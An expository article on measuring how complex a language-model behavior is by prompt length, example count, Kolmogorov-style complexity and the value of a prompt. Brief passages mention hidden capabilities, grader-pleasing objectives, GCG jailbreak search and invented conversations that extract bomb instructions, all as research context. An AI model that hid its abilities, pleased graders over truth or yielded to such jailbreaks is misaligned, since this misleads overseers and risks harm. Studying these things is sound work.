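# Prompt length and example count as measures of how complex a language-model behavior is

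## What it means for a behavior to be simple relative to a model

A language model predicts text, and its output depends heavily on the text that comes before it. Prompt length and example count are two proposed measures of how complex a behavior is for a particular model. Under these measures, a behavior is simpler relative to the model if it takes a shorter instruction or fewer worked examples to produce. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures an object's complexity by the length of its shortest description.

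A few words are enough to make a chat model answer in French most of the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested Command R, a chat model from Cohere, with English requests that told it to reply in French, and 77.2% of its replies were in French on every line. Getting a small text model to play sound chess seems harder. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) tried to make a Pythia model, a plain text predictor with 160 million parameters, continue chess games by giving it up to 1,024 artificial input vectors instead of a written instruction. A small network for each vector computed it from the two players' ratings. He trained these networks on recorded games while keeping the model's own weights fixed, but the model still struggled to produce valid moves. The vectors could have taken the values of any text prompt of the same length, so probably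 no short instruction does better. The result doesn't prove this, because Nordby had a single graphics card and could not train most of his tasks to convergence, and he allows that the model may have some chess ability that his move notation failed to reach.

The two models in this contrast differ as much as the two tasks do. OpenAI's o3 is a far larger model that reasons at length before it answers. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), it had written instructions and a way to look up the legal moves, and it won every game against a player that moved at random. So how complex chess is depends on the model.

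### Tokens, weights and training

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into an embedding, a vector of continuous values (*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, 2026), and everything after that is arithmetic on those vectors. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. They are set in training and don't change in ordinary use. The context is all the tokens available to the model when it predicts the next one, including instructions, examples and its own earlier output.

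Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, for instance with sample conversations and ratings of the model's answers, until the model works as an assistant. Pythia models have only been pretrained, while Command R has also been post-trained.

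### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop, where U is a fixed computer that can run any program. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) suggests picturing the program as written in an ordinary language such as Python.

A very short program can print a string of a million zeros. It needs only a loop that prints "0" and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write down. A string that records a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that quotes the whole string. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits.

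A behavior is "simple" here if it is short to specify. Reciting a particular random string takes no skill, but it isn't simple because it takes a long instruction. Random noise has the highest complexity as measured by K, which is why *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), a notebook page on the subject, rates K as a good measure of randomness but a poor measure of complexity in the everyday sense.

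The conditional form K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer also has y to consult. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) writes it as

K(x | y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }

where |p| is the length of the program p. If y is a copy of x, then K(x|y) is a handful of bits however long x is, because "print y" will do. For the present subject y is a trained model, and the question is how much anyone must add to it. Sometimes the answer is nothing. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) gives the case of a model that reads "1,3,5,7,9" and continues with 11 and 13 unprompted: relative to that model, and given those five numbers, the continuation has complexity zero.

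All of this seems to hang on the choice of computer. The invariance theorem limits how much. If U and V are both general-purpose, some fixed program makes U imitate V, and putting that program in front of any V-program turns it into a U-program. Hence

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of the imitating program and does not depend on x. The same holds with U and V swapped, and for the conditional form. For very long strings the constant hardly matters. For short ones it can swamp everything: if c is 10,000 bits, the theorem cannot settle which of two strings is simpler when their complexities are 50 and 80 bits. A one-line prompt is a short string, which is one reason why Cosma (2026), in *Prompting Complexity*, treats the prompt as a program for one particular model and gives up machine-independence on purpose.

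K also can't be computed in general. The notebook page proves this by contradiction. If a program P could compute K(x) for every string x, we could write a program V that runs through all strings in order of length, uses P to find the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds the length of V. But because V prints that string, the string's complexity is at most the length of V. This contradicts how V chose the string, so P can't exist.

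We can still search for upper bounds on K(x), since the length of any program that prints x and halts is one, and a better search can only lower the bound. Similarly, if a ten-token prompt works, the shortest working prompt has at most ten tokens, but a month of failed searching for a nine-token prompt is very weak evidence that none exists.

### Bits, probabilities and a coin

Description length can also be measured using probability. If a predictor assigns an event probability p, the best code for that predictor's events uses −log₂ p bits for it, which is called the event's code length. An event with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three, because there are eight three-bit codewords for eight equally likely events. A language model assigns each token in a text a probability given the tokens before it, and the code length of the text is the sum of its tokens'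 code lengths. Ten tokens of ordinary English therefore take far fewer bits than ten tokens drawn at random, even though the token counts are the same.

Levin's coding theorem relates K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, to m(x), the probability that the computer U prints x when its program is random bits. When no valid program is the beginning of another, −log₂ m(x) equals K(x) up to an additive constant, so random programs are more likely to produce strings that have short programs. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) proves an analogue for a fixed language model.

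Explaining example counts requires one more idea, the Bayesian predictor. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted so that it lands heads 90% of the time, and the predictor starts by giving the weighted coin a 1% chance and the fair coin 99%. These starting probabilities are the prior. The coin then lands heads eight times in a row. Each head is 1.8 times as likely from the weighted coin as from the fair one (0.9 against 0.5), so it multiplies the odds on the weighted coin by 1.8. After eight heads, the odds have gone from 1:99 to about 1.1:1. The new probabilities, 53% weighted and 47% fair, are the posterior. To predict the next flip, the predictor averages over both possibilities, which gives 0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.5, or about a 71% chance of heads.

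This prediction depends heavily on the prior. After the same eight flips, a predictor that started with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely would give the next flip a 90% chance of heads.

The coin also shows how a number of examples can serve as a proxy for description length. A prior of 1% on the weighted coin corresponds to a code length of about 6.6 bits. Each head adds log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, of evidence for the weighted coin, so that hypothesis becomes the more likely one after eight heads. A hypothesis with a longer code has a lower prior and would need more flips.

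### From strings to behaviors

A string is a single object. Answering in French covers endlessly many requests, and for each of them many replies would do. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, deal with this by defining a task through its possible inputs, its possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a score for each pair of input and output. They then add a threshold δ for the average score. The complexity of a task T given a model with weights θ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the threshold with access to those weights:

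C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program P may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a change to the weights. From here on, "behavior" will likewise mean a range of inputs, a score for judging which outputs are acceptable, and a threshold for deciding when the model shows the behavior.

Whether a behavior counts as simple for a model can depend heavily on the score threshold. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. None of the three pretrained models in their study scored above 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly half a kilobyte, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many, and much longer programs added little. Grade-school math is therefore very simple for this model if the threshold is 70%, but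 fairly complex if it is 78%. Both lengths are upper bounds on the shortest program that reaches each score, so the true ratio could be different, but the gap would disappear only if the search had missed a far shorter program for the higher score, which is unlikely.

Whether an instruction is sufficient also depends on the inputs. Command R passed the French test 77.2% of the time when the request was in English, and 99.3% of the time when the whole prompt was in French. For English requests, a short English instruction is therefore sufficient at a threshold of 75% but not at 95%. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test is scored. An automatic language identifier checks each line of a reply, and the reply fails if any line is in another language. The score measures only the language of the reply, so fluent nonsense in French passes.

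Whether a model shows a behavior can depend on how the behavior is scored. In chess experiments that Kolasani and colleagues ran in 2025, a version of GPT-4o played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. It never forfeited a game through invalid moves or actions, but it drew 90% of the games and won only 3.3%. The model therefore shows the behavior perfectly if the behavior is finishing a game without a forfeit, but fails at almost any threshold if it is beating a random opponent. Most models without special training in reasoning did not meet even the first standard. On average, 71.9% of their games ended because they failed to follow the instructions.

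A low score may also have little to do with the skill being tested. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that newer models make illegal moves even though the prompt lists the legal ones, and suggests that bad formatting may cause some of these errors. If so, a longer prompt that only corrects the formatting would raise the chess score, and its extra length would measure the complexity of the format.

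Nordby's experiment has the reverse problem. His 1,024 vectors cut the model's average loss on chess games from 2.40 to 0.91. Loss is code length per token, so if his figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the code length fell from about 3.5 bits per token to 1.3. That is a large drop, but the moves in his sample outputs were still invalid, and he suspects that the vectors mostly improved surface features such as the formatting of moves.

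### Why alignment researchers want such a measure

Some uses of a complexity measure in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, are fairly modest. Nordby wants evaluators to measure how far a model is from a dangerous capability by how much optimized input it takes to bring the capability out, even if the model hides what it can do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using a complexity measure when deciding whether to publish a model's weights. They reason that if access to the weights barely shortens the program for some harmful task, publishing them does little to make that task easier.

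The more ambitious use of simplicity is to predict what training produces. Post-training data usually fit more than one objective. Suppose developers reward answers that a grader marks as correct. On every question where the grader is right, a model that aims for true answers earns the same reward as a model that aims for answers the grader will accept. Both hypotheses about the model's objective give these data the same probability, so more of these data would leave the odds between them at their prior value. If the prior probability halves with each extra bit of description, an objective that is ten bits shorter than its rival remains about a thousand times as likely.

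This suggests the hypothesis that, among the objectives that fit its training data, a model tends to acquire one that is simple relative to the pretrained model, and that prompt length or example count gives a usable estimate of that simplicity. If this is true, then before post-training, researchers could estimate how simple each candidate objective is and learn something about which one the model is likely to acquire.

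Some evidence connects post-training with this kind of complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 5 million bits to bring the pretrained Olmo3-7B to its best score on GSM8K, while anything beyond 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the post-trained version's score. But the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain part of the drop. The result also shows that training makes the behaviors it targets simple, whereas the hypothesis requires something closer to the converse, that training picks the behaviors that were already simple.

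Prompt length could be a poor measure of an objective's complexity for several reasons. Post-training changes weights, and an objective that a short prompt can express may still be hard to reach that way. Measured lengths are upper bounds, so a ten-bit difference between two objectives may only mean that the search for a short prompt went better for one than for the other. Two objectives that lead to the same outputs on every tested input also get the same measured complexity. To distinguish a truthful model from a grader-pleasing one, someone first has to think of inputs that the two would answer differently.

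## Treating the prompt as a program and the model as the machine

To compare two objectives by the length of their shortest prompts, we have to define what a prompt must achieve and how to measure its length. The definitions that Cosma published in July 2026 are the closest to Kolmogorov complexity, with the prompt as the program and the language model as the computer that runs it.

### The shortest prompt

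Cosma starts from a fixed chat model f and its interface. The interface includes the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the template, which wraps the user's text in the format the model saw in post-training, and the decoding rule, which picks each next token. Decoding has to be deterministic. If the rule always picks the most probable token, for example, every prompt p leads to exactly one output, f(p). The prompting complexity of a text t is the length of the shortest plausible prompt that makes the model output exactly t:

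Ψ_f(t) = min { |p| : f(p) = t }

A prompt is plausible if it is human-readable text and not an arbitrary string of tokens.

People rarely need one exact text. In Cosma's example, Alice has a model expand a few rough notes into a polished email to Bob, who replies in the same way with the same model. The notes contain nearly all the information, and the rest is convention that the model can supply. Alice's notes may have to be almost as long as the email if she needs its exact text, but a few words are probably enough if any polite message with the right date will do.

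Cosma has two looser definitions for such cases. In one, the output only has to lie within a distance ε of the target text, for some chosen way of measuring the distance between texts:

Ψ_f^ε(t) = min { |p| : d(f(p), t) ≤ ε }

He calls this "soft prompting complexity", although it has nothing to do with soft prompts, the usual name for trained input vectors like Nordby's. In the other definition, any output that meets a specification B will do:

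Ψ_f(B) = min { |p| : f(p) ∈ B }

The approximate version is the special case of this one where B contains every text within ε of t. A prompt for any member of B counts, so Ψ_f(B) equals the smallest complexity among B's members. Loosening the specification by adding texts to B can therefore never raise Ψ_f(B).

Answering in French needs a slightly different definition, because one prompt has to work for many different requests. We replace the condition f(p) ∈ B with the requirement that outputs reach the threshold score on average when p is placed before inputs drawn from the chosen range. The behavior's prompt complexity is the length of the shortest p that meets this requirement.

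Cosma limits the search to plausible prompts to keep it close to how people actually write prompts. But a string of odd tokens may trigger an output that no short sentence would. Excluding such strings can only raise the minimum prompt length, so the measured complexity may be well above what it would be without the limit.

Unlike K, prompting complexity is computable in principle. A model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many prompts, and each run has to end, so we could try every prompt in order of length until one works. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁶¹ twelve-token prompts. In practice we can search only a tiny part of that space, so any measurement is an upper bound.

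### Why the choice of model matters so much

The constant in the invariance theorem is the length of a program that makes one computer imitate another. Nobody has found a comparable prompt for language models, such as one that makes Command R answer every later prompt as o3 would, and neither model's training gives a reason to expect one.

Memorized texts show how large the difference between models can be. Suppose one model saw a 5,000-token speech many times in training and recites it when given the title, while a second model never saw it. The first model needs a prompt of perhaps ten tokens. For the second, the prompt has to supply most of the speech, and if the speech doesn't fit in the context window, no prompt works and the complexity is infinite. No useful constant bounds this difference. Cosma accepts that a text one model produces from a short prompt may require a long prompt on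 another model or be inaccessible to it. A prompt length therefore means little unless we also report the model, the template and the decoding rule. We can still compare two behaviors on the same model.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt. This theorem may seem to restore the constant. The proof uses a simple imaginary machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. Lists of these instructions can express any computation. The prompt spells out one such list, and the transformer carries it out, writing every step into its output and using this record to work out what the tapes contain. A fixed rule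 then extracts the answer from the record.

Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer's weights for the purpose instead of training them. They also assume exact arithmetic, room for an output of any length, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the input and the computation. The transformer has to write out intermediate steps, because one that must answer at once can't even tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

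Half of an invariance theorem holds for this one transformer. A trained model is a computable function, so some prompt makes the constructed transformer imitate it. But the obvious prompt has to describe every weight of the trained model, which takes about 512 billion bits for a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each. That makes the invariance constant far too large to be useful. The theorem does not provide the other half, a prompt that makes a trained model imitate the constructed transformer.

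The theorem concerns which functions prompts can make the model compute, and it gives no reason to expect those prompts to be short. The constructed transformer has no French encoded in its weights, so a prompt that makes it answer in French must contain a complete program for doing so. Prompt lengths on such a machine would resemble ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. A trained model is a different and more interesting reference machine because its weights already contain much of what the prompt would otherwise have to supply.

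### Counting prompts and copying texts

If a model's vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vᵏ prompts of k tokens. Under deterministic decoding, each prompt determines the model's response to every input, so for almost any model, these prompts can produce at most Vᵏ different patterns of responses.

Suppose the inputs are 100 yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible patterns of answers, but only about 3.4 × 10²⁵ five-token prompts from a vocabulary of 128,000. Five-token prompts can therefore produce at most about one in 37,000 of the patterns, and nearly all patterns need six or more tokens. This holds however capable the model is. But the count doesn't identify which patterns short prompts can produce, so it can't show that any particular behavior is complex.

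The same count applies to single texts. Fewer than one in 127,999 of the texts with n tokens can have a prompt shorter than n tokens. There is also an upper bound, because a prompt can ask the model to repeat a text and then quote it in full. If the model copies reliably, then for every text t

Ψ_f(t) ≤ |t| + c

where c is the length of the request to copy, perhaps five or ten tokens. For most texts, then, the shortest prompt is about as long as the text itself. The texts that people care about are nearly all exceptions. The copying bound also has exceptions of its own: the text has to fit in the context window twice, once in the prompt and once in the output, and a text of random characters might not pass as part of a plausible prompt.

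A prompt can specify a behavior by listing the right answer to every input, much as a program can produce a string by copying it out in full. This works for a short list of inputs, but the prompt grows with the list.

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the counting bound with an experiment on image classifiers built from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP becomes a classifier when someone writes a short prompt for each class and assigns each image to the class whose prompt matches it best. The researchers built these prompts one token at a time, always adding the token that gave the fewest errors on the training images.

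They then randomly changed some of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Memorizing fully random labels for its 50,000 training images would take about 166,000 bits, but ten prompts of five tokens each, from CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408, can hold only about 780 bits. Prompts this short can't store that many random labels, and the search did fail to fit them. As the researchers changed more labels, accuracy on the training images fell together with accuracy on new ones.

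### How much a given prompt helps

The length of the shortest prompt that produces a text measures how much input the text needs, but not how much a particular input contributes, since a short hint can be decisive and a long prompt can be useless. In *The Value of a Prompt*, Rafael Pass, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, defines a measure of this contribution without treating the prompt as the program.

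A model ordinarily samples each token at random from its probabilities. We can represent all the randomness in one run by a single number ω between 0 and 1. We divide that range into intervals, one for each possible output and as wide as its probability, and the model produces the output whose interval contains ω. Pass treats the first few binary digits of ω as the program and the model with its prompt as the machine. His K_M(z|p) is the smallest number of digits that guarantees the output z when the prompt is p.

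Suppose the interval for z runs from 0.3 to 0.425, so z has probability 1/8. The binary digits 0101 place ω between 0.3125 and 0.375, which lies inside the interval. No three digits are enough, so the shortest program has four bits, while the code length −log₂(1/8) is three. Pass proves that the shortest program is never shorter than the code length and always less than two bits longer, so he can work with the code length, which is much easier to compute.

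The value of a prompt is the number of bits that it saves. Without the prompt, z has code length −log₂ P(z), and with the prompt it has code length −log₂ P(z|p). Subtracting gives

Val(p; z) = −log₂ P(z) − (−log₂ P(z|p)) = log₂ [ P(z|p) / P(z) ]

If a hint raises the probability of a proof from one in a million to one in four, it makes the proof 250,000 times as likely and is worth about 18 bits. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute this by adding up how much the hint changes the log-probability of each token of the proof and of the end-of-output marker. The shortest prompt is far harder to find, because the only known method guaranteed to find it is to try prompts one after another.

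The two measures can give very different numbers for the same text. Suppose a model's most probable output with no prompt is a text of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.7 given the tokens before it. Deterministic decoding produces this text without a prompt, so its prompting complexity is zero. But the probability of sampling it is 0.7²⁰⁰, or about 103 bits, so a prompt that made the text certain would have a value of 103 bits. Conversely, a single trigger token can raise the log-probability of a long output by hundreds of bits, which gives the token a high value even though the output needs only one token of input.

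A classical program could not gain this much from such a short input. If y shortens the description of x by some number of bits, y must be at least about that many bits long, because a program for x can always include y. This limit doesn't apply to a language model. A model also can't be relied on to ignore a misleading prompt, so values can be strongly negative.

Pass gives an example to show that a prompt can have a high value without contributing anything worthwhile. Let z be a random string that the prompt supplies in a form the model copies. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a string of 100 random tokens typically has a code length of around 1,700 bits, and nearly all of them count toward the prompt's value. The same problem can arise when the output is useful. Suppose a model can prove a theorem without help, and the desired output is defined as the proof followed by a random string. A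 prompt that supplies only the string then has a high value, although it doesn't help with the proof.

Cosma's measure would also be high for the random string, since nearly all such strings need prompts as long as themselves. Both measures correctly reflect how hard the string is to describe, so the remedy is to choose the target more carefully. Where a program can check solutions, Pass suggests using the checker's verdict as the target, so that every valid proof counts equally and padding adds nothing to the score. This also brings his measure closer to measuring a behavior, since many different outputs can count as the same behavior.

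### Charging for thinking

Reasoning models generate thinking tokens before they answer. A good hint may leave the probability of the final answer almost unchanged but spare the model most of the thinking, and a comparison of probabilities alone would miss this. Pass therefore adds a charge for computation. For one sampled run of thinking H, the complexity of z given the prompt p is

min over t of { −log₂ P(z | p, first t tokens of H) + log₂ κ(t) }

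where κ(t) is the cost, counted in tokens, of an attempt that uses t thinking tokens. The minimum picks the point in the run at which stopping to answer would have been cheapest. Pass then takes the median over many sampled runs. If he averaged the probabilities instead, one run in a billion that stumbled on the crucial idea could determine the result.

The formula counts thinking tokens on a logarithmic scale because it reflects the total number of tokens that repeated attempts would take. If an attempt uses κ tokens and succeeds with probability g, we need 1/g attempts on average, or κ/g tokens in total. The sum in the formula is the base-two logarithm of κ/g, so doubling the tokens per attempt adds one bit, just as halving the chance of success does. Suppose an attempt typically takes 4,000 tokens without a hint and 500 with it, with the same chance of success. The hint is then worth three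 bits, because producing the answer without it takes eight times as many tokens.

Pass tried this on twelve GSM8K problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The hint was the first step of each problem's reference solution, and he sampled 64 runs with it and 64 without. He measured the hint's value at the 20th percentile, median and 80th percentile of the runs. In six problems, it was positive at all three points. In five of these six, the hint made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer immediately, and helped only after the model had done some thinking. In the other six problems, the hint's effect was harmful, negligible or mixed. Twelve problems are too few to establish how common either pattern is, but the results show that a true and relevant hint can have negative value.

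In a preliminary comparison, giving the same step as a hint had much less effect in the user's message than at the start of the model's own thinking. The template is therefore part of the reference machine in practice as well as in Cosma's definition.

### Why tokens are a poor unit

A token count treats all tokens as equally informative. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a code that gives every token the same length needs log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits, per token. Twelve tokens then take about 204 bits, whether they form a plain sentence or a random string. Code length under a language model is a finer measure. If the model gives each token of the plain sentence a probability of about 1/16, each token takes about four bits and the sentence takes about 48.

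José Hernández-Orallo calls token count a "misleading program length" in *Artificiality's First Exam* and uses the finer price in its place:

c_M(p|t) = −Σ log₂ P_M(pᵢ | t, p₁ … pᵢ₋₁)

Here M is the model that scores the prompt, and t is whatever text comes before the prompt. He uses this score in a test in which models continue sequences. One sequence begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia, and a suitable program for it is the phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". One model can score the phrase while another runs it, which is useful because many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities. The difficulty of an item is the score of the lowest-scoring program found for it plus the logarithm of the number of tokens generated in running that program.

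Twelve models did worse on items with higher difficulty scores on the combined measure, with a rank correlation of −0.79. This is good evidence that the measure tracks real difficulty, but it doesn't separate the contribution of the price from that of the running time.

Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, apply the same kind of measure to whole conversations to estimate how much effort it takes to get harmful output from a model. They count only the user's turns and measure the complexity of each one given the conversation so far, so a reply that follows naturally from the model's last message adds little. Their formal definition measures complexity relative to the person who writes the prompt. A language model stands in for that person, so the result reflects how hard the prompt is to think of.

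They illustrate this with three invented conversations in which a model explains how to make a bomb. One user writes a long fictional scenario, another types a short string that looks like code, and a third makes a plain two-step request.

| User's side of the conversation | Raw length in bits | Price under GPT-2 | Price under LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long fictional scenario | 2,224 | 354 | 352 |
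| Short coded string | 128 | 108 | 134 |
| Plain two-step request | 504 | 103 | 115 |

The coded string is by far the shortest, but the plain request has the lowest score under both models. This ranking seems right for measuring risk, since an ordinary person is much more likely to type the plain request. However, the ranking is not very secure, because the two scores differ by only five units under GPT-2.

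The number of bits needed to encode a prompt with a language model also depends on the text before it. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used a language model to compute the log-probability of the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" It was −39.6 with no preceding text and −26.9 after a short introduction announcing a hate-speech task. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the introduction reduced the prompt's encoded length from 57 bits to 39.

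This affects the idea that an objective ten bits shorter than its rival is about a thousand times as likely. Ten bits is less than the length of one token when all tokens are given equal length, and less than the 18 bits that the introduction saved in encoding a six-word question. Any claim of this kind should come with a description of the code used, and is more credible if it also holds under another reasonable code.

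### What a price in bits buys

Measuring a prompt's complexity in bits also supports a guarantee about new inputs. Suppose someone tries many prompts and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on n examples. Its error rate on new inputs will probably be higher, because this selection favors prompts that did well on those examples by chance. The Occam bound limits how much higher it can be.

For a single prompt chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality covers the case. The probability that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). To cover all prompts at once, we choose a total probability of failure δ and divide it among them. A prompt that costs b bits gets the share δ · 2⁻ᵇ. For a proper code these shares add up to at most δ, because the quantities 2⁻ᵇ act as probabilities. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a prompt's share and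 solving for ε gives

ε = √[ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt's true error rate is at most its observed error rate plus that prompt's margin ε, no matter how many prompts the search tried.

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.13 for a 48-bit prompt and 0.27 for a 204-bit one. If a twelve-token prompt gets 10% of the examples wrong, the finer bit count (48) guarantees a true error rate below 24%, while the uniform count (204) only guarantees one below 37%. Akinwande and colleagues use a slightly looser formula, which would give margins of 0.15 and 0.28.

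They computed such bounds for CLIP prompts at about 95% confidence, once giving every token the same weight and once using weights from LLaMA-7B, a language model. Their search produced the prompts for both CIFAR datasets, while people wrote the prompts for ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes.

| Image set | Error on new images | Guarantee at uniform price | Guarantee at LLaMA-7B's price |
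|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

The language model's complexity scores bring every guarantee much closer to the true error. But a high score doesn't imply that a classifier will do badly. With only 20 training images per class of CIFAR-10, the prompts were guaranteed an error of at most 63.4%, and their true error was 13.8%. A conventional classifier trained on CLIP's image features had a true error of 3.8%, although its guarantee was above 100% and so worthless.

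The bound holds only if the code is fixed before anyone looks at the examples. Otherwise we could pick the winning prompt first and then design a code that encodes it in one bit. Madras and colleagues prove a more flexible version, in which part of the data helps to choose the text placed before the prompt, and therefore the number of bits each prompt takes. In that version, only the remaining examples count toward the size of the margin.

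They tested a related approach on online comments that people had labeled as hate speech or not, using at most 160 examples for each prompt. A handwritten introduction determined each prompt's complexity penalty. When the search minimized the guaranteed limit on error, it found "Is this hate speech?", which got 13.1% of the training examples and 11.2% of the test examples wrong. When it minimized only the training error, it found a much longer question that listed race, religion and other characteristics. The longer prompt got only 8.7% of the training examples wrong, but 14.1% of the test examples.

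That result is consistent with overfitting to a small set of examples, though a three-point gap on one dataset could be chance. The short prompt's error rate was guaranteed to be at most 46.8%, which is hardly better than guessing on a yes-or-no task. With so few examples, even a very short prompt gets only a weak guarantee.

The model also must not have been trained on the examples. Akinwande and colleagues state this assumption but can't confirm it for CLIP, because its developers did not disclose the training data. The assumption fails for the post-trained Olmo3-7B on GSM8K's training problems, which were in its post-training data. A ten-token prompt might score very well on those problems because the model has memorized them, and the bound would then guarantee nothing about new problems.

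## Searching for the shortest text prompt

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵏ prompts of length k, which soon becomes too many to search in full as k grows. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) reports trying every one-token prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters in one to four minutes on a single graphics card. At that speed, trying every two-token prompt from a vocabulary of 65,536 would take between six weeks and six months, and trying every three-token prompt would take at least 8,000 years.

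The search is also hard because prompts are discrete. We can only replace a token with another one, not adjust it slightly to see whether the result improves. If success means producing an exact output, nearly all prompts fail, and a failure doesn't show how close the prompt came. Search algorithms therefore usually maximize a graded score, such as the probability the model assigns to the target output.

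The best-known of these algorithms is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which researchers first used to find jailbreaks, prompts that make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. GCG starts from random tokens and estimates how the target's probability would change if each token's embedding moved slightly. It uses these estimates to list promising replacements for each position. It then tests a batch of prompts that each differ from the current one by a single token, keeps the best, and repeats. Bhargava and colleagues ran 34 rounds of 768 swaps each, or about 26,000 trials, in a space of roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts.

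A search like this gives only upper bounds on the length of the shortest prompt, so it can't show by itself that one behavior is simpler than another. That would also require a lower bound for the more complex behavior.

We can estimate how far a search overshoots the shortest prompt. We could pick a ten-token prompt, record the model's output, and then run the search on that output without giving it the original prompt. If the shortest prompt it finds has 30 tokens, it has overestimated the complexity by at least 20 tokens. This check covers only outputs that we know a short prompt can produce, but if a search often fails it, we shouldn't rely on that search to compare behaviors whose measured complexities differ by only a few tokens.

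### Which outputs can ten tokens reach?

Control theory studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, with a limited set of inputs. Bhargava and colleagues apply it to language models. They fix a piece of text x₀ and allow a prompt u of at most k tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that some such prompt produces under deterministic decoding:

Rᵏ(x₀) = { y : f(u + x₀) = y for some u with |u| ≤ k }

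Here u + x₀ is the prompt followed by the fixed text. The complexity of an output y, given x₀, is the smallest k for which y is in the reachable set. For a whole dataset of pairs (x₀, y), they call a model k-ε controllable if at most a fraction ε of the targets lie outside their reachable sets.

The experiment used passages of 8 to 32 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and searched for a prompt that would make the model's next token a chosen target. The search tried prompts of one, two, three, four, six, eight and ten tokens and stopped at the first success. For up to three tokens, it built the prompt backwards, choosing the best single token and then the best token to put in front of it. For longer prompts, it used GCG. The table gives the share of targets reached with at most ten tokens.

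| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is the easiest test, since a language model often gives the true next token a high probability without any help. The 46.4% for random tokens is a lower bound on the share that can be reached. The counting argument doesn't rule out any of the other targets, because there are far more ten-token prompts than tokens to reach. Some of those targets may be unreachable, or 26,000 trials may have missed the prompts that work.

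A token's probability without a prompt was a poor predictor of the prompt length it needed. Tokens that were already very likely never needed long prompts, but some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. So a target's code length under the model and the length of its shortest known prompt differ in practice as well as in definition.

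Bhargava and colleagues also prove a lower bound on prompt length, though only for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer where tokens exchange information. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average with contributions from the prompt and from the fixed text. Let d be the size of the part of the fixed text's own output that is at right angles to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel this part, and each prompt token can contribute only so much. The desired output is therefore unreachable if

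d > kγ

where γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the maximum size of the prompt's vectors. Any prompt that works must have at least d/γ tokens. No amount of searching could establish this. But a full model has many such layers with other operations between them, and Bhargava and colleagues leave the extension to that case as an open problem.

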